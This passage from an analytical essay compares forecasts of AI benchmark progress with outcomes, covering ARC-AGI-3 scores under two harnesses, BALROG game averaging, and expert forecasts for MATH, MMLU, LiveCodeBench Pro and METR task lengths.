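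The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. These models often identified the effect of a single action but not the general rule behind it, or they misidentified the game as a different one.

Scores then rose very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard |
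| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | not stated |

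The early Standard scores may not be strictly comparable with the later ones, because ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invites models to carry notes from one move to the next.

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 beat five public games that no model had beaten before. Its gain looked smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where The Decoder reported that it roughly tied with two older models. Opus 5 did well in a puzzle with common rules but worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern would fit training on games of this type, though the Witness results can't show what Anthropic trained on. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

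The autumn scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't list the harness used. GPT-6's listed score of 99.95% matches Astra's score on the Provider Adapter, so the other high scores may come from that harness too. Not every company caught up. A DeepSeek model listed in October scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's first benchmark, but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize doesn't publish scores for individual semi-private games, so outsiders can't draw the score distribution behind an official total.

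### One model on two harnesses

A harness is the software that gives a language model the state of the game, manages the model's memory and sends its moves to the game. Models usually reason privately before they answer, but ARC Prize's original harness carried only the visible reply over to the next move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most the last 42 screens. A single hard level can take more moves than that.

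OpenAI tested how much this mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. It kept the model's private reasoning between moves and, instead of dropping old messages, replaced them with a summary, a method called "compaction". The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness.

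These percentages aren't comparable with official scores, because Sol got 13.3% on the public games but 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the same harness. This gap is consistent with *ARC-AGI-3*, which describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize says in its current testing policy that they are harder.

ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that its standard setup leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But in September it began to report two results, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both for each level of reasoning effort:

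| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it keep only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features the model's developer built. For Astra, these are the two that OpenAI had tested in July.

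ARC Prize regards the Standard scores as the like-for-like comparison, because a difference between two models' scores can't come from better memory software. It also thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

Using the same interface for every model may still put some at a disadvantage. A model keeps the reasoning in its visible reply but loses its hidden reasoning after every move, so models that rely mostly on hidden reasoning lose more. This could explain why Astra scored twice as high on the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning, though ARC Prize doesn't offer that explanation.

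In March, ARC Prize had argued against harnesses because people can build knowledge of the games into them. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one public game, tr87, but left it at 0% in another, bp35. That objection mostly doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategies for particular games. Comparing companies is a harder problem because each adapter is different.

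The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores can't be due to luck. ARC Prize reports single runs, and repeated runs would give different scores. But if results in different games are independent, the standard deviation of a 62.7% total over 55 games can't exceed √(0.627 × 0.373/55), or about 6.5 points. In the model of a seven-level game above, a total of 62.7% corresponds to a 91% chance of finishing each level, so losing its memory may have greatly reduced Astra's total by making it only slightly less likely to finish each level.

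The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows how easily the two results get mixed up. Many reports, including one by The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% as if both came from the same test. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

The total also doesn't show how far Astra surpassed the human reference. At max effort on the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human on 96% of levels and 52% fewer per level on average. The formula caps each level's score at 115%, so using half as many actions as the human earns the same score as using 10% fewer. Without the cap, using half as many would earn 400%. The total doesn't account for cost either. Astra's 62.7% run cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

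### Forecasts of ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people, so that a model might solve a game but need far more exploration than a person. Once leading models understood a game, however, they tended to play it about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize described its expectation only afterwards and gave no probability, so it can't be scored.

Manifold had small play-money markets on the benchmark, and these can be checked. The forecasts below come from that site's questions on human scores, on Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* and on Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*

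| Event | Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A score of 50% before July 2026 | 17 June | 15% | No | 0.02 |
| A score of 50% before 2027 | 17 June | 52% | Yes, in September | 0.23 |
| OpenAI first to reach 50% | 1 May | 32% | Yes | 0.46 |
| A model at or above the human baseline in 2026 | 1 May | 16% | Disputable | 0.71 or 0.03 |

Astra passed 50% on both harnesses, so the second and third forecasts don't depend on which one is used. Both questions resolve by ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, whose notes restrict it to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Every Astra run cost more, so the table uses ARC Prize's published results instead.

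The 52% was close to what a simple trend implied. The best score tripled from 0.50% to 1.5% in the 68 days to 1 June, and if it had kept tripling at that pace, it would have reached 47% at the end of December. But the same trend implied only 7% for 2 September, when Astra scored 62.7%.

The rescoring also complicated the question about when a model would reach 50%. Its creator wanted to keep the original rules, under which people had traded, but couldn't calculate scores under them without results for the private games, so the question switched to the easier rules.

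The forecast about the "human baseline" asks for a model that scores at or above it, as judged by the benchmark's creators. Traders disagreed about what that meant. One of them gave it less than 1%, and another expected the best score at the end of the year to be between 4% and 25%. Its outcome depends on the reading:

- If it means a total of 100% on any harness, GPT-6.2 reached it on 17 November.
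- If it means human efficiency, Astra reached it on 2 September, since ARC Prize wrote that Astra "surpasses the human baseline in action efficiency".
- If it means the score of an average tester, Astra's 62.7% is above OpenAI's estimate of 48%, though the two figures come from different games.
- If it means 100% on the Standard harness, the best score known to come from that harness is 62.7%, and the forecast fails.

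The wording fits the first two readings best, which would make the market's 16% a bad miss.

Suppose someone had forecast in March a 30% chance that the best score would reach 80% by the end of 2026. Astra's score on the Provider Adapter meets that threshold, which gives the forecast a squared error of 0.49. Its score on the Standard harness does not, and the error would be 0.09 if no later model reaches 80% there by the end of the year. The first result applies if the forecast specified the leaderboard, which accepts scores from either harness, but there is a good case for the second if it specified "under the official rules of March 2026".

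As in the 2017 dispute over computation, the forecaster would have needed to mention a condition that hardly anyone was discussing at the time. OpenAI published its experiment four months after the benchmark's release.

### BALROG and the game at the bottom of the average

*BALROG* (2024) uses six games that already existed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists them from easy to hard:

1. BabyAI, in which the model follows simple instructions in a small grid of rooms.
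2. Crafter, a survival game in which it gathers materials and makes tools.
3. TextWorld, a set of text adventures.
4. Baba Is AI, a puzzle game in which moving words around changes the rules.
5. MiniHack, a collection of short tasks built from NetHack.
6. NetHack, a game about exploring a dungeon dozens of levels deep, in which death ends the game for good.

BALROG scores each of its six games as a percentage based on how far the model got, and the overall score is the unweighted average. Unlike human-normalised scores, these percentages aren't relative to a typical player's performance. In NetHack, 100% means winning the game, which most people who try it never do.

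OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest average progress in NetHack, at 1.57% over five runs, with a standard error of 0.40. More than half of the models made no measurable progress. In the best single run, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached the third level of the dungeon. GPT-4o made 78% progress in BabyAI, one of the easier games, but 0.4% in NetHack, and its overall score was 32%. All these results are for models from 2024, so they don't show what current models can do.

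o1-preview's 1.57% progress in NetHack added only 0.26 points to its average score across the six games. A model that finished the other five games perfectly but stayed at 1.57% in NetHack would have an average of 84% and a median of 100%.

A geometric mean would make the failure obvious. It is the *n*-th root of the product of *n* scores, and *VISTA* uses it to average scores relative to the median human on AI GameStore, a different set of games. The imagined model with five perfect games and 1.57% in NetHack would get 50% instead of 84%. Doubling its NetHack score to 3.14% would raise the geometric mean to 56%, but the plain average by only a quarter of a percentage point.

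The geometric mean has the opposite fault, because a single score of zero makes the whole result zero. More than half of the models in *BALROG* would have tied at zero, whatever they scored in the other five games.

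## How forecasts of mathematics and coding benchmarks turned out

Forecasters overestimated AI in some games and underestimated it in others. Since 2021, they have mostly underestimated it on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Their largest error on these tests was an underestimate for a set of mathematics problems, but if Google had published one paper a day later, they would have slightly overestimated the result instead.

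### Four benchmarks in June 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best published score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June every year from 2022 to 2025. The table shows the central forecasts for June 2022.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | problems from high-school mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
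| MMLU | multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | recognising what happens in a video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | classifying pictures altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters were 60 to 70 people on Hypermind, a site that pays for accurate predictions. They gave a probability distribution for each score, and the results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside their 90% intervals. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the four results independent, the chance of two or more such misses would have been about 5%. But the MATH and MMLU results were not independent, because large language models set both records.

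Only the forecast for altered pictures was too optimistic. Steinhardt found the contrast somewhat worrying because that benchmark measures reliability, while the other three measure capability.

Steinhardt considered whether the contest had produced poor forecasts. The prizes came to about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be. But he had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH for 2026 using software without that limit. They gave roughly a 75% chance that the best score in 2026 would not exceed the 50.3% reached in 2022. In 2021, Steinhardt had been surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected 52% by 2025. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the forecasters, though few had recorded predictions to check this against.

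### A record set on the day of the deadline

The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a Google language model that appeared on 30 June 2022, the day the forecast was for. The previous record was about 7%, almost unchanged since the forecasters started. If Minerva had appeared a day later, their forecast of 12.7% would have been nearly 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low, even though AI would have been just as capable.

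Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, listed what was new in Minerva:

- It wrote out intermediate steps before it answered.
- Google had trained it further on scientific papers and web pages, and had kept the formulas that earlier collections of web text often filtered out.
- It was very large. The largest version scored 7 points higher than one about a ninth of its size.
- It solved each problem many times and gave the most common answer, which added almost 17 points.

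Voting helps because there are many more ways to get a problem wrong than right. If a model finds the right answer in 30% of its attempts and no single wrong answer in more than 10%, the most common answer will almost always be right, even though most attempts fail. Without voting, Minerva would have scored about 33%, still far above the forecast. No single change explains why the forecast was too low, and two of the changes, the larger model and the repeated attempts, also required a lot of computing. Ape-X's Atari record had a similar mixture of causes.

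Forecasters could have allowed for a jump without knowing what would cause it. If papers that could set a record appear at random, at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of none in *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). Steinhardt later guessed that researchers published about 1.1 serious attempts a year to improve mathematical reasoning. At that rate, the chance of none in the ten and a half months before the deadline was 38%. A forecaster who reasoned this way would have put one peak close to 7% and spread the remaining probability over much higher scores, instead of putting a single peak around 12.7%.

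A large first jump also had a precedent in LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's introduction. Eli Lifland, who made forecasts for the contest, said he would have given high scores more weight if Hypermind had let him combine several peaks in his forecast. He thought 50.3% would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile.

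### Trends from two scores and from several

After the first results, Steinhardt and his research group spent an hour forecasting MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. A year later, *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared these forecasts with the outcome. The table adds two mechanical forecasts. One assumes no change, and the other extends a straight line at the monthly rates Steinhardt had calculated.

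| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No change since June 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Straight line | 85.1% | 81.9% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The Hypermind forecasts for MMLU were again far too low. Several language models already had scores on the test, and the best scores had risen by about 1.2 points a month, but the median forecast implied a rise of only 0.4 points a month. The forecasters seem to have started from the latest score and added a little. One participant suspected that the site encouraged this by displaying the current value next to the question.

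The Hypermind median was low even if researchers had no new ideas for improving the models. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but on the 19 scientific and mathematical subjects it scored 54.9% and Minerva scored 75.0%. Using Minerva for those subjects would have added (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points, for a total of 74.2%. Steinhardt pointed this out in July 2022 and called the median too low.

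Straight-line extrapolation predicted MMLU scores well but overshot on MATH by more than 15 points. The MATH line was drawn through only two scores, 6.9% and 50.3%, and nearly all of the rise between them came from one paper. Steinhardt saw that large early gains on other benchmarks had usually been followed by slower ones, so he assumed that MATH scores would rise 60% as fast as before. This gave a forecast of 71%, which he raised slightly towards the Metaculus forecast.

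Forecasts for games also suffered from too few data points, as with the curves drawn through two Atari medians, and they also erred in both directions. Reasoning from the latest score is less evident in the Atari forecasts, because Brundage extended the rate of improvement. The experts surveyed made a different mistake, in that they tended to give the same number of years whenever they were asked.

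Steinhardt could also check his reasoning, because he had listed possible ways to improve MATH scores and guessed how much each would add. The record of 69.6% came from a version of GPT-4. He attributed 8 points of the gain to training it on its own correct step-by-step solutions and another 11 to a larger model with more and better-balanced training, then subtracted a point because it had seen less mathematical text than Minerva. He had forgotten that newer models also train on more data, but he had foreseen most of these factors, which makes his success look less like luck. That success covers only two questions, however.

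Some people already knew the results being forecast. The participant who complained about the display had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result for months before it became public. Private results like this can make the published record appear to jump, even though the work was done earlier.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a larger test from 2022, in which the institute asked 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to predict events connected with threats to humanity. By the time of the review, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, including four about AI in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to the actual outcomes.

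| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Even a perfect forecaster would not give every outcome a high probability. If each of these percentages is the chance a forecaster gave to a result at least as good as the real one, and the forecaster's distributions are right, the percentage is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, so it averages 50%. Over four independent questions, such a forecaster would have about a one in a thousand chance of averaging 9.7% or less, and about a one in 25 chance of averaging 24.6% or less. The questions are not independent, since the same few language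 models could raise all four results, but the superforecasters' average is still hard to attribute to bad luck.

The forecasters had also reacted strongly to the latest score. Steinhardt found that they first gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, because they had missed Minerva's result, and that they raised their forecasts after learning of it. By June 2023 the record was 69.6%.

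General pessimism about technology can't explain the low forecasts for AI, because the same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture 320,000 tonnes that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured 10,000.

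Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Predicting no change worked poorly for the AI benchmarks MATH and MMLU, missing by about 19 points on both in 2023. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

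Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that Metaculus forecasters had also underestimated progress on benchmarks. However, he cites an earlier analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak and inconclusive signs of a bias towards expecting faster progress than occurred. The direction of the error therefore seems to depend on the type of AI question, and forecasters have most often underestimated progress on questions about benchmark scores.

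### Fifteen programming problems

LiveCodeBench Pro tests language models on programming-contest problems and adds new ones over time. In a late 2025 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the median expert expected the best score on the benchmark's hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter, five years ahead of the forecast.

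A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 had solved only two more than the earlier models combined.

A score on so few problems can be high by chance. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. In ten independent attempts at that success rate, at least one would reach five 39% of the time. A lucky score still counts if scores on later sets are lower, because the question uses the best score on any set. This biases the result upward, as it does for records on Atari 100k.

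The experts probably still underestimated progress somewhat. Their forecast of 14 per cent of 15 problems is about two, and the best single model had already solved one when they answered. They expected about one more in a year, but a new model solved four more within weeks.

The same panel also forecast the length of tasks that AI can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long software tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

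That result passed the public's forecast and nearly matched the other two, with more than seven months left. The year's best result could not end up lower, so any further progress was likely to leave all three median forecasts too low.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the record would reach eight hours in September 2027. But the median expert gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, which implies a marked slowdown after 2026. The superforecasters' date was 2028, which is more consistent with their short-term forecast.

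Errors in such forecasts also affect longer-range ones. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the AI Futures Project says its original model used METR's measurements to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools. In the update, the group moved its estimate of that date only slightly earlier.

### Forecasts for 2025 that came close

Respondents to a survey by the website AI Digest did better. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the results at the end of 2025.

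On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the respondents expected 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their forecast for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, was about 20 points too low.

The survey's timing may have helped, because OpenAI announced o3, a new reasoning model, while the survey was open, so later respondents had newer evidence. The horizon was also only about a year, and forecast errors usually grow with the horizon, as in the random-walk model for the Atari median. A short horizon didn't make the forecast for MATH in 2022 accurate, though, and the Cybench forecast missed by more than the MMLU forecast of that year.

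Steinhardt's forecast for MATH in 2023 was also good. The result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had been slightly too optimistic. The MMLU result was at the 66th percentile. Metaculus's combined forecasts did about as well as his.

Even an accurate growth rate can give a poor forecast if the starting value is wrong. One survey respondent predicted that AI companies' revenue would be about $17 billion in 2025, but it was about $30.5 billion. The survey gave 2024 revenue as roughly $4.5 billion, but the respondent later heard an estimate of $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth to the higher figure would have given $24 billion and removed about half the error. Brundage's forecast about A3C's data had a similar weakness.

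### Calculators and wrong answer keys

Under different rules, Steinhardt's median forecast of 73% for MATH in 2023 would have been too low instead of slightly too high. The paper that reported the 69.6% score also described a way to choose among a model's answers that scored about 10 points higher than majority vote. Steinhardt excluded that result, which was almost 80%, because the method's training had used data that the rules did not allow. He was both forecaster and judge on this question, though he expected most rulings to be clear.

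Soon after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs reached 84.3% on MATH. Readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether such a score should count. One, who had helped collect the human results for MATH, objected that a program can try a thousand possibilities and pick the one that works, so the test would no longer measure problem-solving. People had taken it without calculators. Another reader replied that the text of the Metaculus question did not forbid this. The rule appeared only in a comment from early 2022.

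The dispute resembles the one over harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. But Atari has no equivalent of the rule about training data, because an Atari agent is supposed to train on the games it is tested on.

If 5% of the official answers to a multiple-choice test are wrong, a model that knows every subject perfectly will score 95%. Such errors can make a forecast look too optimistic, but they can't explain most of the misses described here, in which scores on benchmarks such as MATH and MMLU rose faster than people expected. They matter most near the top of the scale. In 2022 the median forecast on Metaculus for MMLU in 2025 was 93%, and at that level a few errors could decide whether a forecast comes true. Errors in game benchmarks can raise or lower a score, as happened with the human reference for Video Pinball and the stray digit in MuZero's Asteroids score.
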